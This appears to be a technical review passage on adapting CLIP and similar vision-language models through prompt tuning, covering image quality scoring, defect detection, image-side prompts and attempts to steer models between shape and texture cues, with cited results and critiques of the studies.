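Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Blind Image Quality Assessment via Vision-Language Correspondence*, argue for fine-tuning CLIP's weights. They point out that recognition and quality assessment seem to need opposite kinds of features from an encoder. Recognising two parrots in a blurred image requires features that blur hardly affects, whereas scoring the image's quality requires features that change with blur. If CLIP's training had made its embeddings too insensitive to blur, tuning a text prompt couldn't restore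 the lost information.

Their model, LIQE, compares each picture with 495 texts of the form "a photo of a cityscape with blur artifacts, which is of bad quality". The texts combine nine kinds of scene, eleven kinds of distortion and five levels of quality. A softmax gives each text a probability, and adding up the probabilities of all texts with the same quality level $c$ gives $p(c\mid x)$. The final score is

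$$\hat q(x)=\sum_{c=1}^{5}c\;p(c\mid x)$$

so a picture with probabilities of 0.1 for "fair" (3), 0.6 for "good" (4) and 0.3 for "perfect" (5) scores 4.2. Zhang and colleagues trained both encoders on six datasets, with one loss for ranking pairs of pictures by quality and two others for recognising the scene and the distortion.

Zhang and colleagues also tested simpler versions of LIQE that used only the words "good" and "bad". Without training, the average rank correlation across the six datasets was 0.693. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.890, and the full LIQE reached 0.922. They write that fine-tuned models predict quality much better than prompt-tuned ones, but they didn't test a model with tuned prompts.

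Later models combine the two approaches or replace parts of CLIP. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Prompt Learning on Blind Image Quality Assessment*, keep CLIP's weights frozen but add learned prompts to both encoders and train an extra module to combine their outputs. They call the result MP-IQE. Song, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *BPCLIP*, keep only CLIP's text encoder, which embeds 40 adjectives about image quality. Pictures go through a separate ResNet-50, which they fine-tuned after its training on ImageNet. These are the results on KonIQ-10k:

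| Method | What training changes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-IQA | Nothing | 0.695 |
| CLIP-IQA+ | Two text prompts | 0.895 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP with "good" and "bad" | CLIP's weights | 0.898 |
| MP-IQE | Prompts in both encoders and an added module | 0.898 |
| LIQE | Both encoders | 0.919 |
| BPCLIP | A separate image encoder and added modules | 0.932 |

Tuned prompts did almost as well as fine-tuning CLIP with the words "good" and "bad". The two results come from different image encoders and different splits of the dataset, so the small difference means little. CLIP-IQA, CLIP-IQA+ and BPCLIP all used the same official training-test split. On that split, tuning two prompts closed 0.200 of the 0.237 gap between untuned CLIP and the best model in the table.

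Scores for the same method can differ widely between papers. Song and colleagues list LIQE's correlation on KonIQ-10k as 0.807, while Zhang and colleagues report 0.919. Differences in training data may explain this, but a gap of 0.02 between two papers still isn't good evidence that one method is better.

The case for fine-tuning looks stronger on SPAQ and TID2013, two datasets that neither LIQE nor CLIP-IQA+ was trained on. LIQE's correlation was slightly higher on SPAQ (0.881 against 0.864) and much higher on TID2013 (0.811 against 0.632). However, three of LIQE's six training datasets contain artificial distortions, as TID2013 does, while CLIP-IQA+ was trained only on photographs with natural flaws. Separating the effect of the weights from that of the training images would require tuning prompts on all six datasets too.

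The conflict between recognition and quality is also mild. Zhang and colleagues' model classified scenes correctly 90.8 percent of the time when trained only on that task, and 89.8 percent when also trained to judge quality. Its quality correlation was 0.915 with or without the scene task. One encoder can therefore represent both what a picture shows and how degraded it is.

BPCLIP's high score is weak evidence of what CLIP's image embeddings contain, because BPCLIP doesn't use them. It combines features from five depths of its own image encoder, starting with shallow ones. In separate runs on KonIQ-10k, removing CLIP's text encoder lowered BPCLIP's correlation only from 0.928 to 0.919.

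### Learning damage without the product's name

Quality scores rank all kinds of photographs on one scale. In defect detection, the pictures may all show the same product, and the damage may cover a tiny part of it. In the hardest version of the task, the detector has no pictures of the product to learn from. For example, a detector trained on damaged cables and hazelnuts might have to find scratches on a metal plate.

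Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *AnomalyCLIP*, argue that the product's name gets in the way. CLIP learned to match objects with their names, so a text such as "a photo of an anomalous bottle" may mainly match bottles, broken or not. They replace the name with the word "object" and tune two prompts:

$$\text{normal}=[V_1]\dots[V_{12}]\,[\text{object}],\qquad \text{damaged}=[W_1]\dots[W_{12}]\,[\text{damaged}]\,[\text{object}]$$

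The $V$ and $W$ are learned vectors, as in CoOp, but each prompt has its own set. The difference between the two text embeddings gives one read-out direction that all products share. If the prompts included product names, each product would have its own direction, and training could test only the directions for products in the training set. A new name might produce an unhelpful direction.

The model compares the image embedding with the two prompts to detect whether the picture shows damage, and compares each patch's vector with the same prompts to locate the damage. Training therefore uses two losses, one based on a label for each picture and one based on a mask of the damaged pixels.

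Zhou, Pang and colleagues also change both of CLIP's encoders. In the image encoder, attention lets a few patches dominate the vectors of all the others, which helps recognition but blurs the location of damage. They replace part of this calculation, without any training, with one that compares the patches' value vectors (the information that attention passes on) with one another, so each patch mostly keeps its own information. In the text encoder, they insert extra learned tokens into the first nine layers.

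Across the datasets tested, prompts containing "object" did as well as or better than prompts containing the product's name, both for whole images and for individual pixels. Prompts learned with "object" still worked when the real names were substituted afterwards, but less well. These experiments support the view that names are unnecessary and sometimes harmful.

Their main measure is AUROC, the chance that a random damaged picture scores higher than a random intact one, expressed as a percentage. Guessing gives 50. They calculated AUROC separately for each product in a dataset and then averaged the results, so the average measures how well the prompts detect damage within a product, but not whether the scores are independent of the product. If intact bottles scored 0.7 and damaged bottles 0.8, while intact screws scored 0.2 and damaged screws 0.3, both products would have a perfect AUROC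 even though the intact bottles scored higher than the damaged screws. Pooling all the products before calculating AUROC would test whether the scores depend on the product.

### How much the prompts contribute

Zhou, Pang and colleagues added the changes to ordinary CLIP one at a time to measure the effect of each. The table gives the gain in AUROC points on two collections of industrial product images, MVTec AD and VisA. For each test, they tuned the model on the other collection.

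| Change | Whole pictures, MVTec AD | Whole pictures, VisA | Pixels, MVTec AD | Pixels, VisA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered attention | 0 | 0 | 21.6 | 6.9 |
| Tuned prompts with "object" | 24.5 | 27.3 | 21.1 | 40.2 |
| Extra tokens in the text encoder | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The attention change had no effect on scores for whole pictures because it affects only the patch vectors, so nearly all of the gain there came from the prompts. But the row for prompts combines the new template with training on labelled defects. In another experiment, adding the two losses raised the AUROC for whole pictures from 68.8 to 91.5 on MVTec AD and from 61.1 to 82.1 on VisA. The model therefore needed labelled examples to find a good direction, and leaving out the product's name was not enough.

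Prompts tuned with only a damaged-or-intact label for each picture still reached an image-level AUROC of 89.9 on MVTec AD and 82.2 on VisA. Pixel masks mattered more for locating the damage than for detecting it.

The pixel results are less certain. *GlocalCLIP* (Ham, Jung and Back, 2024) builds on AnomalyCLIP by learning separate prompts for whole pictures and for patches. In its ablation, averaged over several industrial datasets, altering the attention and using patch vectors from four layers instead of one raised pixel AUROC from 33.4 to 92.2. Tuned prompts and extra text tokens together added only another 2.8 points. For whole pictures, the attention and layer changes added 0.3 points, and the prompts and tokens added 5.0.

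Using several layers may explain part of the disagreement, since Zhou, Pang and colleagues took patch vectors only from the last one. The starting value of 33.4 means that intact pixels usually scored as more damaged than damaged ones. Reversing the scores would have given 66.6, so the patch vectors already contained some information about damage.

Both ablations agree that the prompts account for most of the improvement on whole pictures. They disagree about its size, and much of the disagreement comes from the baselines. Ham and colleagues ran plain CLIP, CoOp and AnomalyCLIP again. These are the AUROC values for whole pictures on four industrial datasets:

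| Method | Who ran it | MVTec AD | VisA | MPDD | BTAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | Zhou, Pang and colleagues | 74.1 | 66.4 | 54.3 | 34.5 |
| Plain CLIP | Ham and colleagues | 83.3 | 71.7 | 71.2 | 82.7 |
| CoOp | Zhou, Pang and colleagues | 88.8 | 62.8 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| CoOp | Ham and colleagues | 82.1 | 77.7 | 76.0 | 77.7 |
| AnomalyCLIP | Zhou, Pang and colleagues | 91.5 | 82.1 | 77.0 | 88.3 |
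| AnomalyCLIP | Ham and colleagues | 91.5 | 81.4 | 76.9 | 87.5 |

AnomalyCLIP's results hardly changed, but plain CLIP did much better in the later runs. AnomalyCLIP's advantage shrank from 53.8 points to 4.8 on BTAD, and to between 5.7 and 9.7 points on the other three datasets. The wording of plain CLIP's prompts may be one reason. Zhou, Pang and colleagues used "normal" and "anomalous", while the baseline in Ham and colleagues' ablation used "damaged", which is more common in captions. If so, choosing better words would have achieved some of the gain without tuning.

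CoOp's results are also evidence about the product names, because Zhou, Pang and colleagues kept the names in its prompts. In their runs, CoOp did worse than plain CLIP on VisA, which fits the idea that names stop learned prompts from working on new products. But in the later runs, it beat plain CLIP on VisA by 6 points and came within a point of AnomalyCLIP on MPDD. The direct comparison between "object" and the names is better evidence than CoOp's results, but the names may do only modest harm.

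GlocalCLIP improved only slightly on AnomalyCLIP. Across six industrial datasets, it raised average AUROC from 86.1 to 87.2 for whole pictures and from 94.2 to 95.2 for pixels. Separate prompts for whole pictures and patches seem to help a little, but two prompts already provided most of the benefit.

### Does damage have one direction?

If the prompts had learned what damage looks like, rather than something peculiar to the training set, they should also work on very different pictures. Zhou, Pang and colleagues applied prompts tuned on MVTec AD's pictures of industrial products to brain scans, where the damage to detect is a tumour. AUROC on three sets of scans was between 90.3 and 94.6, compared with 56.5 to 78.4 for plain CLIP.

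The baseline problem applies here too, because plain CLIP scored between 84.8 and 90.2 on the same three sets in Ham and colleagues' runs. Tuning the prompts on industrial defects may therefore have improved tumour detection less than the original comparison suggests, although the tuned prompts' AUROC above 90 shows that the learned direction carried over.

When Zhou, Pang and colleagues tuned the prompts on images of colon polyps instead, AUROC rose from 90.3 to 95.5 on one set of brain scans but fell from 80.1 to 70.9 on chest X-rays. They suggest that polyps look somewhat like brain tumours but not like the signs of COVID-19 in a lung. CLIP's embeddings probably have no single direction for damage. The prompts learn a direction that suits the kinds of damage in the training images, and it works on other images to the extent that their damage looks similar.

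Some defects also depend on what the product should look like. A scratch looks like damage on almost anything, but a circuit board with a missing part can look undamaged. Prompts that don't mention the product can't specify which parts it should have. This may be why AnomalyCLIP did no better than plain CLIP on one type of circuit board in VisA, with an AUROC of 62.2 compared with 62.6. PatchCore, a method that learns from intact examples of the product, scored 94.6 on VisA overall, about 12 points more than AnomalyCLIP. Ham and colleagues also list logical errors among the problems that future methods need to handle.

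### Generated pictures

For both quality and defects, CLIP's image features held information that hand-written prompts used poorly, and tuning on labelled pictures found a better direction. Generated pictures may well fit the same pattern. A detector based on the final features of CLIP's image encoder did fairly well in Park and colleagues' comparison, so those features contain useful traces. Ordinary prompts probably use these traces poorly, because few of CLIP's training captions can have described pictures from generators that didn't exist yet. Labelled examples for tuning are also easy to make.

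Detecting generated images would use the same method as judging quality, with two starting texts such as "a real photograph" and "a generated picture" tuned on labelled examples of both. However, Park and colleagues found the best traces in middle layers, which a text prompt can't use. The best layer also differed between generators, so a direction learned from one might fail on another, as with polyps and chest X-rays.

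Tuned prompts would have an advantage over a linear classifier only if they worked better on new pictures, as CoOp did on sketches. CoOp's success is only weak evidence that tuned prompts would recognise pictures from a new generator, because the words "real" and "generated" may be less informative than the class names were for sketches.

It would also be hard to tell what the prompts had learned. Suppose that all the real photographs in the training set were compressed and all the generated pictures were not. In this invented example, two directions separate the training pictures perfectly, and a positive score means "generated":

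| Picture | Direction that follows the generator's traces | Direction that follows compression |
|---|---|---|
| Real, compressed | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Generated, uncompressed | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Real, uncompressed | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Generated, compressed | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Only the last two rows show the difference. A test on a new generator wouldn't show it if its pictures were also uncompressed, because they would still score positive on the compression direction. This is a realistic worry, since Ramos and colleagues could predict compression settings from CLIP's embeddings with a linear probe.

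Content can mislead a detector in the same way. If most generated pictures are portraits and most real ones are landscapes, the tuned prompts may only detect faces. Generating pictures from the real photographs' captions would make the subjects similar, and saving every picture with the same settings would remove the difference in compression.

Even then, a detector might rely on visible mistakes such as garbled lettering or a hand with six fingers, in which case it is still judging content. Heavily recompressing all the test pictures would help to show whether it relies on these mistakes or on faint traces in the pixels, because recompression destroys the traces but leaves a sixth finger in place.

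## What changes when the learned prompts are added on the image side?

CLIP compares a text prompt with a finished image embedding, so the prompt can't use image information that is lost before the image encoder's final layer. An image-side prompt changes the picture or adds vectors inside the encoder, so the frozen weights produce a different embedding for the same photograph.

| Form of prompt | What training learns | Where it enters |
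|---|---|---|
| Drawn mark | Nothing | The picture |
| Learned border | Pixel values | The picture |
| Shallow tokens | One or more vectors | Beside the patches, before the first layer |
| Deep tokens | Separate vectors for each layer | Several layers, or all of them |
| Joint prompts, as in MaPLe | Text vectors, and linear maps that turn them into image tokens | Both encoders |

### A red circle

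The simplest image-side prompt is a red circle drawn on the image, which needs no training. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023) tested whether CLIP could match a list of bird body parts to points in a photograph, one for each part. For each point, they made a copy of the photograph with a red circle around that point, then used CLIP to compare the copies with texts such as "an image of the beak".

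CLIP found the right point for 46.5 percent of the names when Shtedritski and colleagues circled each point, and for 15.8 percent when they cropped the picture around it. Guessing would give 8.2 percent. Requiring each name to take a different point raised the results to 58.2 percent with circles and 25.5 percent with crops. The researchers suggest that circles work better because they keep the context. A small crop around an eye may not show that it belongs to a bird.

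CLIP probably learned what such marks mean from pictures that people had annotated, although these seem to be very rare. Shtedritski and colleagues used a classifier to search 6 million images from YFCC15M, then checked the 10,000 most likely matches by hand and found only 70. Circles worked better than arrows, squares or crosses, and red worked better than four other colours. Larger models were much better at using the circles. With one-to-one matching, ViT-B/16 scored 22.2 percent and ViT-L/14 scored 47.9 percent, although their patches are nearly the same size.

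An edit meant to select part of a picture, such as the circle, can also change what the embedding represents about that part. When the researchers drew a circle on synthetic faces, the share of faces that the best-performing model assigned to categories such as "criminal" and "thief" rose from 63.9 to 80.9 percent. They suspect that the training data included police footage and missing-person reports with circles around people.

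### Pictures with several correct answers

A learned prompt doesn't have to resemble anything people draw. Menon, Chandratreya and Vondrick (2022), in *Task Bias in Vision-Language Models*, trained such prompts to make CLIP favour one kind of answer over another. One example picture shows a building, a person standing and the written word "note", so "building", "stand" and "note" are all correct answers.

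Menon and colleagues collected photographs with labels for the largest object, the action or the written text. They embedded two correct answers for each picture, such as its object and its action, and tested which was closer to CLIP's embedding of the image. Overall, the kind of answer made little difference, with the object closer than the written text 50.3 percent of the time. For most individual pictures, however, one answer scored much higher than the other, and it was hard to tell from the picture which it would be. A few small words could score higher than a large object. They call this task bias.

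The scoring may exaggerate these preferences if it used the softmax at CLIP's usual temperature, which makes small differences in similarity look large.

Menon and colleagues trace the bias to the image embedding. A small network given only this embedding could predict which of the two answers CLIP would pick about 72 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent for always guessing the answer CLIP picked more often. The embedding therefore explains part of CLIP's choice, but the two answer texts must matter too.

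They also argue that text prompts can't solve the problem, because the image embedding may hold only the information relevant to one task. Hand-written prefixes such as "This is a photo of text which reads" had large but inconsistent effects. But even when a prefix fails, the embedding may still hold the information needed for the other task. Arias and colleagues, for example, got CLIP to name either of two colours from the same embedding by changing one word. A probe for each kind of answer would better test what the embedding holds.

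To redirect the embedding, Menon and colleagues trained an image-side prompt $\phi$ for each intended task $k$. The loss for one picture is

$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(u_\phi\cdot v_k)}{\sum_j\exp(u_\phi\cdot v_j)}$$

where $u_\phi$ is the embedding of the picture with the prompt, $v_k$ is the embedding of the correct answer for the intended task, and the sum covers the correct answers for all the tasks being compared. Every answer began with "This is a photo of a", so the prompt couldn't succeed by favouring a particular prefix.

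They tried borders of learned pixels, one or five pixels wide, and a single learned token placed beside the patches. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the narrow border contains 2,676 numbers and the wide one 13,140. The same prompt goes on every picture. The table gives the percentage of held-out pictures for which the intended answer was closer:

| Intended answer, and the alternative | No prompt | 1-pixel border | 5-pixel border | Learned token |
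|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, not text | 50.3 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 99.5 |
| Text, not object | 49.7 | 82.9 | 95.2 | 99.2 |
| Object, not action | 48.7 | 67.6 | 81.1 | 100 |
| Action, not object | 51.3 | 56.3 | 96.2 | 100 |
| Action, not text | 43.7 | 80.9 | 97.6 | 100 |
| Text, not action | 56.3 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 100 |

The prompts clearly changed which answer was closer. But both answers were correct for every picture, so these percentages don't measure recognition. A prompt could score 100 percent by moving all image embeddings towards verbs and away from nouns, without making any action easier to recognise.

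Menon and colleagues also tested whether the prompts for objects helped CLIP choose the right object from the full list of categories. Accuracy rose from 20.5 percent without a prompt to 37.3 percent with the narrow border and 27.5 percent with the token, but only to 20.8 percent with the wide border. The narrow border improved recognition most, even though it was the weakest at redirecting the embeddings towards objects. Menon and colleagues suggest that the wide border helped so little because it makes pictures too unlike CLIP's training images.

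Even the 17-point gain may not come entirely from better visual features. If a prompt adds the same vector $d$ to every image embedding, the score for class $c$ becomes

$$(u+d)\cdot w_c=u\cdot w_c+d\cdot w_c$$

apart from rescaling. The last term is a constant for each class, like the constants that a linear probe learns. It could raise accuracy by favouring common labels or correcting for a class text that is too close to every picture. Subtracting the average change in the embeddings and repeating the recognition test would show how much of the gain came from a shared shift.

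### Tokens inside the encoder

A learned token changes the embedding through attention. Without prompts, an attention head gives the class token $\sum_j a_jv_j$, a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. In the first layer, adding prompt tokens changes this average to

$$(1-m)\sum_j a_jv_j+m\,v_P$$

where $m$ is the share of attention that goes to the prompts and $v_P$ is the weighted average of their value vectors. Suppose 60 percent of the attention went to a dog and 40 percent to the lawn. If the prompts take half, the dog gets 30 percent and the lawn 20, so their ratio stays the same.

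The patches receive information from the prompts in the same way. Their vectors have changed by the second layer, so the ratio between dog and lawn can change too. *Dual Modality Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Pre-Trained Model* (Xing, Wu and colleagues, 2022) similarly says that prompts can affect the class token by redirecting its attention among the patches or by supplying information of their own.

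Deep prompting adds new learned tokens at later layers as well as at the input. Xing and colleagues found that this worked better than adding tokens only at the input. With 16 training pictures per class, deep image tokens averaged 76.9 percent accuracy across 11 datasets, compared with 75.9 percent for CoOp.

*MaPLe* (Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) tunes prompts for the text and image encoders together. It learns two text tokens at each of the first nine layers. A separate linear map at each layer turns these 512-number tokens into 768-number image tokens. Gradients from both encoders therefore train the same text tokens.

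They trained on half the classes in each of 11 datasets and tested separately on those classes and on the other half. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Method | Classes seen in training | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, hand-written prompts | 69.3 | 74.2 |
| CoOp | 82.7 | 63.2 |
| Deep image tokens only | 80.2 | 73.4 |
| Deep text tokens only | 81.7 | 73.8 |
| Both, learned separately | 82.2 | 74.1 |
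| MaPLe | 82.3 | 75.1 |

Image tokens alone raised accuracy on the training classes by 11 points, with the class texts unchanged. Deep text tokens raised it slightly more, so changing the image embeddings has no clear advantage over changing the text embeddings for ordinary recognition. CoOp's low score on new classes came partly from its training settings, since it reached 70.0 percent with the settings used for CoCoOp.

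MaPLe trains 3.55 million numbers, nearly all of them in the linear maps, while CoOp trained only 2,048 in this comparison. *MMLoP* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2026) shows that joint prompting can work with about 11,500. It reports a harmonic mean of 79.7 percent for the two kinds of classes, compared with MaPLe's 78.6. Its training also penalises changes from CLIP's original embeddings and removes the average shift from the class texts, so the smaller prompts aren't the only difference from MaPLe.

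### New features or a new use for old ones?

Image-side prompts could improve recognition by making the encoder detect features it previously missed, or by leaving the features mostly unchanged and altering how they affect the label. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* by comparing the features inside CLIP before and after MaPLe.

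PatchSAE is a sparse autoencoder trained on the 11th of the 12 layers of a ViT-B/16 without learned prompts. It works on the vector for each patch and has a dictionary of 49,152 directions. Some of these directions responded to a particular kind of object, and others to a colour, a style or a written word.

For each class, Lim and colleagues counted how many patches activated each direction. They then compared the most active directions in ordinary CLIP and MaPLe. The table gives the average number per class for some of the datasets, using only classes that MaPLe had seen in training:

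| Dataset | Active in both | Lost | Gained | CLIP accuracy | MaPLe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| Pets | 11.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| Textures (DTD) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

EuroSAT gained the most new features, followed by DTD. Surface patterns matter more in these two datasets than in most of the others, so image-side prompts may change the features more when the task depends on such patterns. But larger changes in features didn't always come with better accuracy. On flowers, accuracy rose by 32 points with almost no change in the most active features. On EuroSAT classes that MaPLe hadn't seen in training, MaPLe gained an average of 2.3 features per class, but accuracy fell from 62.4 to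 55.8 percent.

Lim and colleagues also tested whether the active directions affect the label. They replaced the layer's output with PatchSAE's reconstruction and switched selected directions on or off. On ImageNet, ordinary CLIP's accuracy was 68.3 percent with the original output, 64.8 percent with all directions on and 0.1 percent with all of them off. Switching off the directions most active for a picture's class lowered accuracy sharply, while switching off the same number of random directions had little effect unless many were switched off.

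Lim and colleagues then kept only the most active directions for each class and compared CLIP with MaPLe. MaPLe was more accurate with the same number of directions, even when they used ordinary CLIP to choose which to keep. The choice depends on each picture's true class, so it reveals part of the answer, but it does so for both models. They conclude that prompting mostly links existing features to the right classes.

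The flower results support this conclusion well, but the experiment doesn't show which part of MaPLe makes the new links. The text prompts change the read-out, and the image tokens can still affect the last layer, which comes after the features PatchSAE measures. Testing MaPLe's class texts with the original image embeddings, and the original class texts with MaPLe's image embeddings, would help separate these two effects.

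The method may also miss features that only the prompted encoder detects, because PatchSAE learned its dictionary from ordinary CLIP and ImageNet pictures and may have no direction for them. Counting active patches also misses features that become stronger or weaker in the same patches. The results are therefore better evidence that CLIP's familiar features survive prompting than that nothing else changes.

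### A learned bias or changed attention?

If the features stay much the same, learned image prompts may mainly add fixed information about the dataset. Alternatively, they may make the class token attend more to the object and less to the background. *Understanding the Multi-modal Prompts of the Pre-trained Vision-Language Model* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compared these two explanations using deep prompts trained separately in each encoder.

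For pictures that ordinary CLIP got wrong and the prompted model got right, Ma and colleagues estimated how much each token contributed to the match between image and text. The relative contributions of the patches hardly changed, while the prompts themselves contributed a lot. The distance over which tokens attended to one another and the spread of their attention also stayed about the same. Ma and colleagues conclude that the prompts work mainly as a learned bias that adapts CLIP to a dataset without greatly changing how it processes each picture.

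To check this, they replaced the prompts with one learned vector per layer in both encoders and added that vector to every token in the layer. With 16 training pictures per class, this reached 79.5 percent accuracy, compared with 77.8 percent for separate prompts in both encoders and 76.9 percent for MaPLe.

The result shows that added vectors are enough to adapt CLIP, but it doesn't rule out changed attention. Ignoring normalisation, let $x_i^{\top}Ax_j$ be the score that determines how much token $i$ attends to token $j$. Adding a vector $b$ to both tokens gives

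$$(x_i+b)^{\top}A(x_j+b)=x_i^{\top}Ax_j+b^{\top}Ax_j+x_i^{\top}Ab+b^{\top}Ab$$

The last two terms are the same for every $j$, so the softmax cancels them. The term $b^{\top}Ax_j$ differs between patches, so the added vector can shift attention from some patches to others. The attention measurements are therefore better evidence for Ma and colleagues' explanation than the success of the replacement is.

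Menon and colleagues, by contrast, found visible changes in attention. In photographs of sticky notes on objects, the prompt for written text increased attention to the notes, while the prompt for objects increased attention to the things around them. Both findings can be right because Menon and colleagues trained their prompts to choose between different contents of the same picture, whereas Ma and colleagues trained theirs to classify datasets in which most pictures have one main subject. There was less reason to redirect attention in those datasets. Menon and colleagues' evidence also consists of example pictures, not averages over a dataset.

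### Sketches, blur and resolution

These studies mostly measure recognition, so they provide only indirect evidence about sensitivity to low-level statistics. The closest result comes from Khattak and colleagues, who trained prompts on ImageNet photographs and tested them on sketches and on renditions such as paintings and cartoons. Accuracies are in percent:

| Method | Photographs | Sketches | Renditions |
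|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, hand-written prompt | 66.7 | 46.2 | 74.0 |
| CoOp | 71.5 | 48.0 | 75.2 |
| MaPLe | 70.7 | 49.2 | 77.0 |

MaPLe did slightly worse than CoOp on photographs and slightly better on the other pictures. This suggests that its image tokens didn't make recognition depend more on photographic colour and texture. But the differences are less than two points, MaPLe also changes the text prompts, and sketches and paintings differ from photographs in more than texture.

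*Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning* (2025) states that joint prompts improve robustness to differences in resolution, atmosphere and viewing geometry between satellite images. Differences in resolution and atmosphere are low-level, but images that differ in them often also show different places or seasons. Testing the prompts on blurred or shrunken copies of the same images would show whether they help with resolution itself.

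Judging image quality tests low-level information more directly. On this task, Pan and colleagues' prompts in both the image and text encoders did about as well as two tuned text prompts used with a different image encoder. For ordinary photographs, the original embeddings may already hold most of the quality information these prompts can use.

The cue-conflict test would be a useful next step. Tu and colleagues found that CoOp hardly changed shape bias, while full fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered it. Image tokens fall between these methods because they change the image embeddings but not the weights. If they mainly add a learned bias, tuning them on ImageNet should change shape bias less than full fine-tuning did. Tuning them on DTD's textures might lower shape bias more, given the new features that Lim and colleagues found on that dataset. Probes for compression and blur, trained separately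 on the embeddings before and after tuning, would show whether the tokens also change how much low-level information the embeddings hold.

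## How far can prompts steer a model before its weights have to change?

Tuning a text prompt changes the read-out and tuning an image-side prompt changes the embedding, but neither changes the model's weights. The fullest measurement of how far prompts can steer a model comes from models that answer in words, because a user can tell them which cue to use. Gavrikov and colleagues tested 19 models that join an image encoder, usually CLIP's, to a large language model. The language model receives the encoder's vectors and the question, and writes an answer.

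### Asking for shape or texture

The pictures came from the cue-conflict test, and each combined one object's shape with another's texture. The neutral question was "Which option best describes the image?", followed by the 16 categories. Shape bias was between 53 and 74 percent for every model except GPT-4V, which had a shape bias of 48 percent.

Gavrikov and colleagues then asked some of the models to identify "the primary shape" or "the primary texture" instead. Asking for texture usually changed the answers more than asking for shape, which often had about the same effect as the neutral question. Synonyms of "shape" and "texture" also shifted the answers to some extent, so the models weren't reacting only to those two words.

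Hand-written questions may not be the best ones, so the researchers also ran an automated search. A separate language model proposed a question, received the resulting accuracy and shape bias, and proposed another. One question, about surface characteristics and patterns, lowered LLaVA-NeXT 7B's shape bias from 59.4 to 50.9 percent and its accuracy from 82.6 to 78.3 percent.

The search had the largest effect on InternVL-Chat 1.1, whose shape bias ranged from about 49 to 72 percent, a difference of 23.3 points. The neutral question gave 68.3 percent, so the search lowered shape bias by about 19 points but raised it by only about 4. Accuracy changed little. Gavrikov and colleagues call the range a lower bound, since a better search might widen it. But they searched and scored on the same pictures, so the questions might have less effect on new ones.

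Altering the images changed shape bias much more than changing the prompt did. Adding noise, which destroys texture, raised InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias to 91.7 percent, and shuffling patches, which destroys shape, lowered it to 6.1 percent. Both alterations also reduced accuracy. The model can therefore use either cue when the other is removed, but none of the prompts the researchers tried made it ignore a cue that was still present.

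Instructions also steer people only partly. In control experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, participants told to name the texture and ignore the shape still had a shape bias of about 70 percent, down from 96 percent with neutral instructions. They could presumably see the textures, so incomplete steering is not a sign that the information is missing.

To test a more clearly low-level cue, Gavrikov and colleagues made 1,200 greyscale pictures that combined the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the coarse structure, among those that followed either photograph:

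| Model | Neutral question | Search for a higher value | Search for a lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 34.5 | 38.6 | 32.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 52.4 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

Only the changes to 38.6 and 48.7 were statistically significant. The full range was less than 6 points in both models, about a quarter of the range for shape and texture in InternVL-Chat 1.1. This may be because people often write about shapes and textures but seldom about spatial frequency, so the models have had less chance to connect frequency with words.

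These models date from 2023 and 2024. Models from 2025 or 2026 may follow such instructions better, but there doesn't seem to be a published repeat on them. The results may also depend on the test. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that OpenCLIP models show no clear shape preference on the cue-conflict pictures but consistently show one on a refined benchmark. It also finds that sensitivity to both shape and texture contributes to OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. Strong steering towards one cue might therefore lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, even if it does little to reduce accuracy on cue-conflict pictures, where either answer counts as correct.

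### Which part of the model drops a cue?

The language model seems to do more than pass on the image encoder's preference. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 models with their encoders, which they tested using zero-shot classification. The whole model's shape bias ranged from 9.5 points below its encoder's to 7.4 points above, and the two often made mistakes on different pictures.

Gavrikov and colleagues also examined the probabilities that three models assigned to each answer. The models usually assigned nearly all the probability to either the shape answer or the texture answer. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, these were the two most probable answers for only 17.7 percent of pictures. The researchers conclude that the encoder supplies both cues and the language model uses only one.

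The extreme probabilities are weak evidence by themselves, because a softmax can turn a small lead into near certainty, as it does in CLIP. The second most probable answer is better evidence, since its rank doesn't depend on how sharply the softmax separates the scores. It would help to know how often the encoder's own ranking puts both cues in the top two. If it rarely does, the imbalance starts before the language model. The ignored cue can't be entirely lost, because a different question about the same picture can elicit it.

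LLaVA v1.5 is trained in two stages, and only the second changes the language model's weights. After the first stage, 14.5 percent of its descriptions mentioned more than one of the categories, and after the second, 7.0 percent did. Both stages used the same frozen image encoder, which suggests that training the language model made it settle on one cue more often. But the first-stage descriptions were about twelve times as long, which left more room to mention both.

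*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) likewise attributes conflicts between vision and language to arbitration inside the model rather than perception. It also describes a way to steer a model without a prompt or any change to its weights. The method averages a layer's activations over altered pictures, such as one of a blue banana, subtracts the average over the originals, and adds the resulting direction to the activations for other pictures.

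### Why the result carries over only partly to CLIP

A language model processes the question and the image vectors together, so the question can affect which visual information it combines. CLIP computes the image embedding without using the text, and it was trained on captions, not instructions. Adding "identify the texture" to all 16 class texts would move their embeddings in much the same direction, so most of the effect would cancel when the classes are compared. Wording such as "something with the surface of a clock" would shift each class differently and might work better.

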